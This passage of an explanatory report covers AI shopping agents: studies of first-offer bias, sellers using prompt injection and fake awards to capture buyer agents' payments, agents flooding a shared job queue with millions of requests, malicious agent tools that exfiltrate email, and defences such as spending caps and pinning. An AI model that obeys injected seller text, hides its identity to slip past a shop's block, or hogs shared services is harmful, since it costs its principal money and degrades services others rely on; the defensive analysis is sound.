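When the search tool matched words and showed ten results at a time, the leading commercial models did better than a simple strategy of ignoring amenities and buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the tool instead returned the three best matches at once, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible consumer welfare. These models could get the facts they needed by talking to sellers, but they had more trouble finding the right sellers. That trouble came only partly from the market's search tool, because the agents wrote the queries and decided whom to contact.

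One hope for shopping agents is that they can consider far more options than a person would. In this market, more options led to worse purchases. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. (They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more.)

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its consumer welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the study. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to many unsuitable businesses fills the agent's working memory and makes a poor early offer more likely.

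### The first offer wins

Early offers matter because the agents rarely waited for another. GPT-4o always accepted the first offer. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller.

GPT-4.1 fell outside that range when hiring contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The published percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each may rest on as few as 15 purchases. With a sample that small, one different choice would change a 14-to-1 split to 13 to 2, cutting the ratio from 14 to 6.5. The bias is too strong to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

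An agent that favors the first offer it receives harms the customer when a later offer would have been better, but not when the offers are equally good. The bias also does harm when sellers respond to it. If a restaurant wins more orders by replying a second sooner than by charging a dollar less, it will spend its money on faster software instead of lowering its prices.

### Fake awards and hidden instructions

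Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. This text included fake awards, invented reviews, warnings that competitors' food was contaminated, and two strengths of prompt injection. The stronger injection was a fake emergency message that rival restaurants were under investigation.

| Buyer's model | Chose the first offer | Response to manipulation |
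|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | Resisted nearly all of it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Mostly resisted, but had some weakness to the stronger injection |
| GPT-4o | 100% | Sent all payments to the manipulator after prompt injection |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | The same, and fake awards and reviews also worked |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | The same, and fake awards and reviews also worked |

The results for GPT-4.1 are unclear. Bansal and colleagues count it among the resistant models, but a caption in Microsoft's summary calls it significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

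Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate, but it still took the first offer 93% of the time. A developer that tests its agent only against dishonest sellers would miss a weakness that honest but fast sellers can exploit.

### Newer models

These models are old, and later studies use different tasks, so they can't show how much the figures have changed, but they do show that both problems persisted in newer models. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests booking agents, checks a model for first-offer bias before measuring how it weighs price, quality and brand, because a model that takes whatever comes first isn't choosing on those preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents still strongly favoured the first option. In the 2025 experiments, the leading models had shown little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, which is a different bias from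 favouring the first offer received.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* also expresses the effect of marketing language as a dollar amount. If an agent is equally likely to buy a plain kettle for $20 and an identical one labelled "bestseller" for $23, the label is worth $3 to the seller. The amount can be large because the label strongly influences the agent, or only because the agent gives little weight to price, so the paper warns against using these amounts to rank models.

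In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose between a well-known brand and a fictional one with identical specifications. They normally preferred the known brand, but switched in 50% to 73% of cases when the fictional brand's description mentioned clinical trials or satisfied users. GPT switched in 15% of cases when the claims were subtle, 69% when they were moderate and 93% when they were aggressive. Gemini's rates were 12%, 99% and 100%, while Claude responded most to moderate claims. Switching did the buyer no harm because the products were identical, but a seller with a worse product could make the same claims.

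Sellers' agents may learn to tailor their descriptions to AI buyers without being told to. *Toolflation* (2026) reports that sellers' agents did this in a market for software tools and so distorted the market. The buyers ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a buyer's developer can fix alone

First-offer bias is one of the easier problems for a developer to solve without anyone's cooperation. Ordinary software can hold back offers until, say, three have arrived or ten minutes have passed, then show them to the model together in random order so it can't tell which came first. The developer can also reduce each offer to a few fixed fields, as in the CaMeL design, so that sellers have nowhere to put a fake award.

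An agent that waits will miss some good offers because they expire. Its waiting also does little for other customers. If 99 buyers out of 100 still take the first offer, restaurants will keep competing on speed, and the one agent that waits can only pick the best of the resulting prices. The provider of a popular model could change this by making all the agents that run on it wait. The market's operator could remove the advantage of responding first across the whole market by releasing all offers at the same moment.

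Other problems depend more on the operator. An agent can't choose a restaurant that the search tool never lists, although it can try several queries or consult a second directory. It can check a claimed award with the organisation that gives it, but a market that checked once for all buyers would save each of them the trouble.

### Four markets for the same belongings

The 69 employees in Project Deal could report whether they felt well represented, which simulated customers can't do. Anthropic ran the experiment in December 2025 and published it in April 2026. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee got a budget of $100. Their agents then traded in four separate markets at the same time, with the same people and belongings in each.

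Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the four markets. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The other three were for comparison. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, so it could estimate how much the choice of model mattered.

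For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its principal around 12% or 13% of the price on a typical deal. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

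Afterwards, the participants saw their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. They rated deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If they had ranked the two at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

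These ratings are a weak test of whether people can notice poor representation. A deal can seem fair to both sides and still be worse for one of them than what a better agent would have got, particularly for a broken bike with no obvious price. An average near 4 could also come from deals that people considered unfair in opposite directions. The participants were volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, and one had asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler. People might check the terms more closely when more money is at stake, as with a mortgage.

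More generally, people are likely to miss such a gap because prices vary a lot anyway. Suppose the prices a person pays for comparable goods have a standard deviation of $10, and one agent pays $2.50 more than another on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the person would need about 250 purchases with each agent. A company whose agents make thousands of purchases could detect it in a day.

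A developer therefore can't treat customer satisfaction as evidence that its agent bargains well. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked were willing to pay for such a service. The developer could instead pass a small random sample of requests to a second model and compare the prices the two models get. It could also show each customer what others recently paid for similar goods, so that a seller who learns that similar bikes sold for $60 can object to a price of $38.

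### Proving who an agent is and what it may spend

The agents in both experiments could buy without proving anything, because the organisers ran the market. A real shop needs to know whether a customer authorised the purchase, and the customer needs a spending limit the agent can't exceed. A card number meets neither need well, since anyone who has it can try to spend up to the card's limit.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has customers authorise their agents' purchases through *mandates*. According to Bansal and colleagues, these are cryptographically signed, and Google developed the protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a customer who is present signs a *cart mandate* to approve the exact goods and price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions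 such as a maximum price and a deadline. If a dispute arises, the mandate shows what the customer authorised.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched a different scheme in the same month, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. It gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so a thief who copies the token can't spend it elsewhere. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals mainly with identity. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it apart from an unknown bot.

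Because the payment limits in these schemes are enforced outside the model, they hold however persuasive the seller is, but they don't prevent a bad purchase within the limit. If a customer has authorised up to $450 for a laptop and a seller talks the agent into paying $440 for one worth $200, the payment goes through. The customer's signature also doesn't show whether the seller will deliver.

### Agents that enter without permission

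An agent that can identify itself can be easier to block, which gives its developer a reason not to identify it. Disclosure is part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" in Amazon's store. Amazon sued a few days later. *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf.

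On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that an appeal court suspended the order about a week later. The appeal court set the order aside on 4 August.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The user's computer carries out each step, and Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and California anti-hacking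 laws.

A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop directly, or on one with more autonomy. The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and they left open claims based on contracts. They noted in a footnote, quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog, that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. That moves some of the risk from the developer to the user, who has agreed to those terms and could lose an account if the agent breaks them.

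Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The contract question is still undecided.

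Amazon also used a faster remedy on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

Both sides have a reasonable argument. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out, since it objects that they bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages. The appeal court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", and found Amazon's warning that Comet might not pick the best product or price weak and abstract. The Magentic Marketplace results make that warning plausible for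 agents in general, but don't show that Comet shops badly.

A developer whose agent enters a shop without permission should expect to lose access at any moment, even if the access is legal. The agent needs to recognise a refusal, stop, and tell its principal, who may have been counting on the purchase. If it looks for a way around the block, the shop will have a stronger case against the developer and the principal. An agreement with the shop would also let the agent use a limited payment token, so nobody has to trust it with a password.

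### One purchase with numbers

Suppose a developer is setting the rules for an agent that will buy a refurbished laptop. The figures are illustrative. Honest sellers ask between $400 and $500, with every price in that range equally likely, and each offer costs the agent $3 to obtain and compare.

The lowest of *n* offers averages 400 + 100/(*n* + 1) dollars, which is $450 for one offer, $433 for two, $425 for three, $420 for four and $417 for five. The fifth offer saves an average of $3.33, slightly more than the $3 it costs to get. A sixth would save only $2.38, so the agent stops at five.

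The developer sets a spending cap of $460 and has the payment system enforce it. All five offers exceed $460 only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so the cap rarely blocks a good purchase. A cap of $420 would block a third of good purchases.

**Verification threshold.** Suppose 2% of sellers take the money and never deliver. The agent can pay $5 for a check of a seller's identity and record, which exposes nine out of ten frauds. The check saves 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of the price on average, so it is worthwhile for purchases above about $278, and the laptop costs well over that.

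In 5% of purchases, the agent misunderstands what its principal wants and buys the wrong laptop, which costs $150 to put right. If the sale allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the principal catches four out of five of these mistakes in time. The right to cancel is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $150 = $6 per purchase, so the agent should accept an offer without it only if the price is at least $6 lower.

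There is still a 0.5% chance that someone tricks the agent into paying for something worthless. Without a spending cap, the thief could take the $3,000 available on the principal's card.

| Expected loss from | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A seller that never delivers | 2% × $417 = $8.33 | 0.2% × $417 = $0.83 |
| The wrong laptop | 5% × $150 = $7.50 | 1% × $150 = $1.50 |
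| A worthless payment | 0.5% × $3,000 = $15.00 | 0.5% × $460 = $2.30 |
| Total | $30.83 | $4.63 |

The first row assumes that fraudsters ask the same prices as honest sellers, but they can ask for less because they never have to supply a laptop. If they always undercut honest sellers, the agent will pick a fraudster whenever at least one of its five offers comes from one, which happens 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of the time. Without the check, it would lose about $40 on average, more than the $33 it saved by comparing five offers instead of taking the first. With the check, it loses about $4, and the total in the last row rises to $7.80. Checking also becomes worthwhile for any purchase above about $58.

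An agent that compares more offers therefore needs to verify sellers more often. The developer can set how many offers the agent compares and when it verifies sellers, but the proportion of fraudulent sellers depends on the market. If that proportion were 10% instead of 2%, at least one of the agent's five offers would come from a fraudster 41% of the time, and its expected loss to fraud would be about $17 even with the check.

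## Calling services and tools that others run

Agents can interfere with each other without exchanging a message. When a shopping agent checks whether a shop has an item in stock, it sends a request to the shop's *application programming interface*, or API, a service that other programs can call. The service can answer only so many requests a second, and thousands of other agents may be calling it too. They share its capacity just as the ten agents in the earlier example shared one pool of credits, even though their developers may not know of each other.

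The early internet had the same problem, and its engineers solved much of it with rules that each computer follows on its own.

### Halving and adding one

Computers send data over the internet in small packets. If packets reach a relay point, or *gateway*, faster than it can pass them on, it stores some and discards the rest. The receiver acknowledges each packet, and the sender resends any packet whose acknowledgement doesn't arrive in time. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) describes a failure of this system in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley, California, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Many senders were resending packets that were only late, so the network carried the same data several times when it was already overloaded.

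Jacobson and Karels wrote new rules for senders. A sender's *window* is the number of packets it may have in transit at once. After each round trip without a loss, the sender adds one packet to its window. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the window. Engineers call this scheme *additive increase, multiplicative decrease*.

The cut has to be a fraction because of how queues grow. Let *N* be the new traffic in each period and *γ* a factor for the traffic that the previous period's load leaves behind or sets off, including repeats. The load in period *i* is then

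*L*ᵢ = *N* + *γL*ᵢ₋₁,

which grows exponentially once *γ* exceeds 1, so senders that cut by a fixed amount would soon fall behind. The increase has to be small because a network fills quickly and empties slowly. If senders also grew by a fraction, they would overshoot again and again.

The rule also tends to even out the shares. Suppose two senders use a link that drops packets from both whenever they have 24 in transit between them:

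| | Sender A | Sender B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| After both halve | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Six round trips later | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| After both halve again | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Six round trips later | 13.5 | 10.5 | 3 |

Halving both senders' windows halves the difference between them, while adding the same amount to each leaves the difference unchanged. If the senders also grew their windows by multiplying them by the same factor, A's window would stay three times as large as B's.

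In a test by Jacobson and Karels, four computers each sent a megabyte over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Under the old rules, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and one of the four transfers got only half a kilobyte a second. Under the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the link ran at full capacity. Two transfers got 8 kilobytes a second and the other two got 4.5, because of differences in the receiving computers. The sending computers could keep the total within the link's capacity, but only the gateway, where all the traffic meets, has enough information to guarantee equal shares.

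Part of this improvement was in each sender's own interest, since resending a packet that is only late wastes the sender's capacity along with everyone else's. But halving the window mainly makes room for others, and a sender that skips it while the rest comply gets more capacity. It helped that Jacobson and Karels put the rules into Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, so computers running it slowed down without their users having to decide to.

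### Senders that don't slow down

By the end of the 1990s, more programs were sending data without any such rule. If sender A in the example holds its window at 18 whatever happens, B's window grows to 6, B loses a packet, and its window drops to 3 and starts growing again. B averages about 4.5, less than a fifth of the link, because it cuts its window after a loss and A doesn't.

Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three senders that slowed down when their link was congested and a fourth that sent at a constant rate over the same link. The higher that rate was set, the less the other three got, until they were shut out. When the router gave each sender an equal turn instead of serving packets in order of arrival, the constant sender got about a quarter of the link's capacity.

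Equal turns let the router divide its own link fairly, but it still couldn't make anyone stop sending packets that would be discarded further on. In another simulation, the unresponsive traffic crossed the shared link and then reached a much narrower one, which discarded most of it. The restrained senders therefore lost capacity to packets that were never delivered. With one unresponsive sender, equal turns prevented most of this waste. With three unresponsive senders and only one restrained sender, useful traffic fell to 35% of the maximum with equal turns and 10% without.

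Floyd and Fall concluded that it was no longer possible to rely on every developer to include congestion control, and that routers should restrict senders that use too much bandwidth during congestion. They wanted the restrictions partly as an incentive, because a program that routers would throttle anyway gains little by omitting congestion control. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, a document for the internet's standards body, also supports further work on how routers can deal with traffic that doesn't slow down during congestion.

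A developer that limits how often its agent calls a busy service is in B's position. Others may use the capacity this frees, as in the two-road example.

### One request becomes 64

Agents put the most load on a service when it is already failing, because they retry failed requests. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish", since each one uses more of the service's time to improve a single caller's chance of success. Retries do no harm when failures are rare and brief, but they make an overload worse.

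Retries also multiply when services call one another. Suppose a travel agent calls a flight-search tool, the tool calls a booking service, and the booking service queries a database. Each of the three makes up to four attempts. If the database is overloaded and every query fails, one customer's question causes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries, because each attempt by one layer triggers four by the next. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the same figure for three layers of ordinary web software, and Amazon calculates a 243-fold increase for five layers with three attempts each.

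A language model can add a layer of retries that its developer has overlooked. If the software around the model makes four attempts and reports a failure, the model may call the tool again. If it does so three times, the 64 queries become 256.

The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the failure on. The service can help by returning an error that means "overloaded, don't retry". The agent's software has to treat this error as final instead of letting the model decide whether to retry. The software also shouldn't resend a malformed request, because it will fail every time.

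Retrying a payment is also risky, because a request that times out may still have gone through, and a second attempt could buy the laptop twice. A well-designed API lets the caller attach a unique number to each purchase, so the service recognises a repeat and doesn't charge again. An agent shouldn't automatically retry a payment to a service that lacks this feature.

### Waiting, budgets and breakers

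With *exponential backoff*, a caller waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, up to a maximum. The waits need a random element, called *jitter*. Suppose 1,000 agents simultaneously lose their connection to a service that can handle 100 requests a second. If they all try again exactly one second later, about 900 fail again. If each retries at a random moment in the next 20 seconds, the service receives about 50 requests a second and can answer nearly all of them.

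Jitter also helps with routine work. Amazon found that clients often sent requests in the first few seconds of a minute or just after midnight, and that spreading them out let the same servers do more. For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine a fixed offset instead of a new random one each time, because overloads that follow a regular pattern are easier to trace.

A *retry budget* limits the share of a caller's traffic that can be retries. Google's *Handling Overload* describes clients that make at most three attempts per request. With that limit alone, traffic can grow to nearly three times its normal level when a data centre rejects most requests. If retries are also limited to 10% of each client's requests, traffic grows to only about 1.1 times its normal level.

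Google's clients can also hold back new requests, using nothing but their own recent record. Each one counts the requests its application has attempted in the last two minutes and the number the service has accepted. It then drops a new request without sending it, with probability

(requests − 2 × accepted)/(requests + 1),

or zero if that is negative. An agent that has attempted 100 requests and had 20 accepted would drop 59% of new ones. The factor of 2 deliberately lets some doomed requests through so that the client notices quickly when the service recovers. The method works less well for clients that call only now and then, because their record tells them little.

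A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a service once too many have failed, then lets a trial call through after a while. (Reid and colleagues used the term more broadly, for any hard limit on an agent's actions.) A breaker adds no load to a service that is failing badly, but it can flip between calling and not calling, and Amazon warns that this switching is hard to test and can delay recovery. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, compared breakers with a scheme in which successful calls add to the number of retries allowed. That scheme switches less abruptly and seems to do better at low failure rates, though it adds some load at high ones.

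A small company doesn't have to build all this itself. The standard setting in AWS's client software already includes backoff, jitter and a retry quota, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. As with Berkeley Unix, whoever supplies the default decides how most callers behave, so the companies that publish popular agent frameworks can do far more to protect shared services than any one of their users can.

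### When overload outlasts its cause

In a *metastable failure*, a service stays overloaded long after the original fault is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for these failures.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 400. Callers give up on a request after 10 seconds and make up to four attempts. A fault stops the service for one minute, and requests build up in a queue that the service handles oldest first. Counting retries, about 72,000 requests are waiting when the fault ends. The service needs 72 seconds to clear them, so by the time it reaches a new request, the caller has given up. Every request therefore times out and is sent three more times, which raises the load to 1,600 requests a second, and the queue keeps growing. The service spends all its capacity on requests that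 callers have abandoned, although normal demand would use only 40% of it.

What happens next depends on the callers:

| What callers do | Requests per second | Does the queue shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| Make four attempts | 1,600 | No |
| Make four attempts with exponential backoff | 1,600, after a short delay | No |
| Limit retries to 10% of their traffic | About 440 | Yes |
| Stop calling (circuit breaker) | Close to 0 | Yes, but calls may all return at once |

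With the 10% limit, only about 26,000 requests are waiting when the fault ends, and new ones start getting through after half a minute.

Backoff fails here because it postpones requests without cancelling them, and new callers that haven't yet seen any failures keep arriving (Brooker, 2022). Backoff does reduce the load when a few callers each do one job at a time, since a waiting caller doesn't start anything new. It may therefore work well when a developer tests a single agent, even though a million users' agents could still keep a service down.

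For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures at companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries kept more than half of them going. The outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to turn away traffic to recover. Because companies publish reports only on serious incidents, these figures don't show how common such failures are.

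Careful callers couldn't have prevented all of these failures. In one case at Twitter, a longer queue filled the servers' memory, and clearing that memory slowed the servers, which lengthened the queue further. Requests kept failing even after engineers cut traffic to more than 20% below its level before the failures began, and the service recovered only when they restarted it.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

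Anthropic found that agents can overload a system on their own. It asked a group of agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

At 30 requests a second, one such program makes 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours, and ten make that many in a little over two hours. Each agent could reasonably expect more requests to improve its chances, and because the agents were so similar, they all sent more at once. This produced the load without any agent having to attack anything.

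If one agent had held back, it might only have lost its place. Suppose ten agents compete for slots and the system fills each free slot by picking a request at random. If nine agents ask 30 times a second and the tenth asks once every ten seconds, the tenth gets about one slot in 2,700. The operator could remove the advantage of asking repeatedly by numbering the jobs and serving them in order, which would work even with uncooperative agents. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative their model is.

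### Strain on real services

Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve coding agents and *crawlers*, which are programs that collect web pages in bulk for AI companies. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) reports a 300% surge in automated traffic that strains servers and brings website owners no new revenue.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made up about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia stores copies of those near its readers. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the central servers.

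This can push a service over its limit even if the total number of requests stays the same. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second, behind a cache that answers 90% of requests, so that together they can serve 3,000 a second. If crawlers change the mix so that the cache answers only 80% of the same 3,000 requests, the database has to handle 600 a second, twice its capacity.

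GitHub, the largest host of shared code, had to revise its capacity plans because of coding agents. It began a tenfold expansion in October 2025 and by February 2026 realised it had to prepare for thirty times its scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. Its chief technology officer blamed months of poor reliability on agents creating much more load than the company had expected. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, which reports this explanation, casts doubt on a chart GitHub published in support and raises the question of why other companies' services held up. GitHub (2026) recorded five more incidents in August, while use continued to grow. This growth doesn't show that agents caused any particular outage, and most of the agents were presumably doing useful work that someone had asked for.

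Providers protect themselves mainly with *rate limits*, which cap how many requests a caller may make in a given time. According to *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025), a provider has to decide how much of the service each request uses, whether to count by network address, account or access key, and over what period. Someone with many accounts can get around a per-account limit, so verified identity matters here too.

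Usage limits may not protect a service from many similar agents, because providers often set limits that add up to more than they can deliver. In an example from Google, a service with 10,000 processors lets four large customers use up to 13,000 between them, on the assumption that they won't all need their maximum at once. That assumption is reasonable for an email service and a calendar, but less so for thousands of agents that run on one model and respond to the same news at the same time.

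### Tools from strangers

An agent can also install software that someone else wrote. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools such as a calendar or a database. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has its own directory of add-ons, called skills. Almost anyone can publish an MCP tool or an OpenClaw skill. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) calls tools the main way an agent can do harm in the real world, because they turn the model's text into actions.

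In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that an MCP tool for sending email had been harmless for fifteen versions before the sixteenth secretly sent a copy of every email to the tool's author. In February 2026 the firm examined 2,857 OpenClaw skills and found 341 malicious ones, nearly all from a single campaign. Many posed as useful add-ons and told users to install another program, which stole passwords. Someone who picked five of those skills at random would have had a 47% chance of getting at least one that was malicious. Real users don't pick at random, but choosing by popularity isn't a reliable safeguard, because a directory's popularity counts are easy to inflate.

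*Pinning* protects against a safe tool that later becomes harmful. The developer records the exact version it has reviewed, along with a digital fingerprint of the code, and its software runs only that version. This would have kept the altered email tool out of any system that had pinned an earlier version. Pinning doesn't help if the first version is already malicious, and the developer has to review updates promptly or miss security fixes. A developer also can't pin a tool that runs on its supplier's computers, because the supplier can change the code without changing anything the developer sees.

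Narrow permissions limit what a bad tool can do. A weather tool doesn't need to read files, so the developer can run it in an environment without any. The email tool is harder to restrict because it needed the same permission it abused. A developer could have stopped it only with a check outside the tool, such as a mail server that rejects any recipient the agent hasn't named.

The developer can also quarantine a tool's output, for instance by passing only expected fields, such as a temperature and a date, to the model that acts. As with messages from counterparties, this blocks hidden instructions. It also keeps out very long text, which Wibowo and Polyzos note can push an agent's safety instructions out of its limited working memory. They also warn that false records in an agent's long-term memory can affect what it does much later. Quarantine helps limit these records, but it doesn't check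 whether the temperature is correct. Deleting a bad tool doesn't delete what it wrote to memory, so the developer should record which tool supplied each entry.

### A limit that wasn't connected

Limits on what software can do also matter when the fault is the developer's own. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, put new code on its order-routing computers, but a technician missed one of the eight. On 1 August 2012, orders meant for the new code set off an old function on that machine, which the firm had stopped using years before and which no longer detected when an order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth more than $6.6 billion and lost over $460 million.

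Knight's staff received 97 automated emails about the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, they removed the new code from the seven machines where it worked, which made those machines malfunction too. Other investors were also affected, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

US law already required brokers to prevent this. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that check every order before it goes out. The controls must reject orders that look like mistakes or would exceed a preset limit on the firm's exposure. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges with no such check.

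Regulators required the check because competition gives brokers a reason to skip it. The check delays each order slightly, and high-speed traders prefer the fastest broker. A broker that skips it wins their business, while other investors bear part of the cost when an order goes wrong.

The rule places the limit on the participant because an exchange sees only the orders it receives, while the broker sees what a firm has sent to all of them. On the internet, the gateway is better placed to apply a limit, since it handles all the traffic on a link and each sender knows only its own. A spending cap on an agent that buys from many shops belongs with the agent's developer, who can track purchases across all of them. A limit on total calls to a service belongs with the service, because it receives the calls from every agent.

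Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have reached the limit in less than a second. The Commission fined the firm $12 million, in its first case under the rule. A developer that caps its agent's spending can avoid Knight's mistake by having the agent try to exceed the cap before launch and checking that the payment fails.
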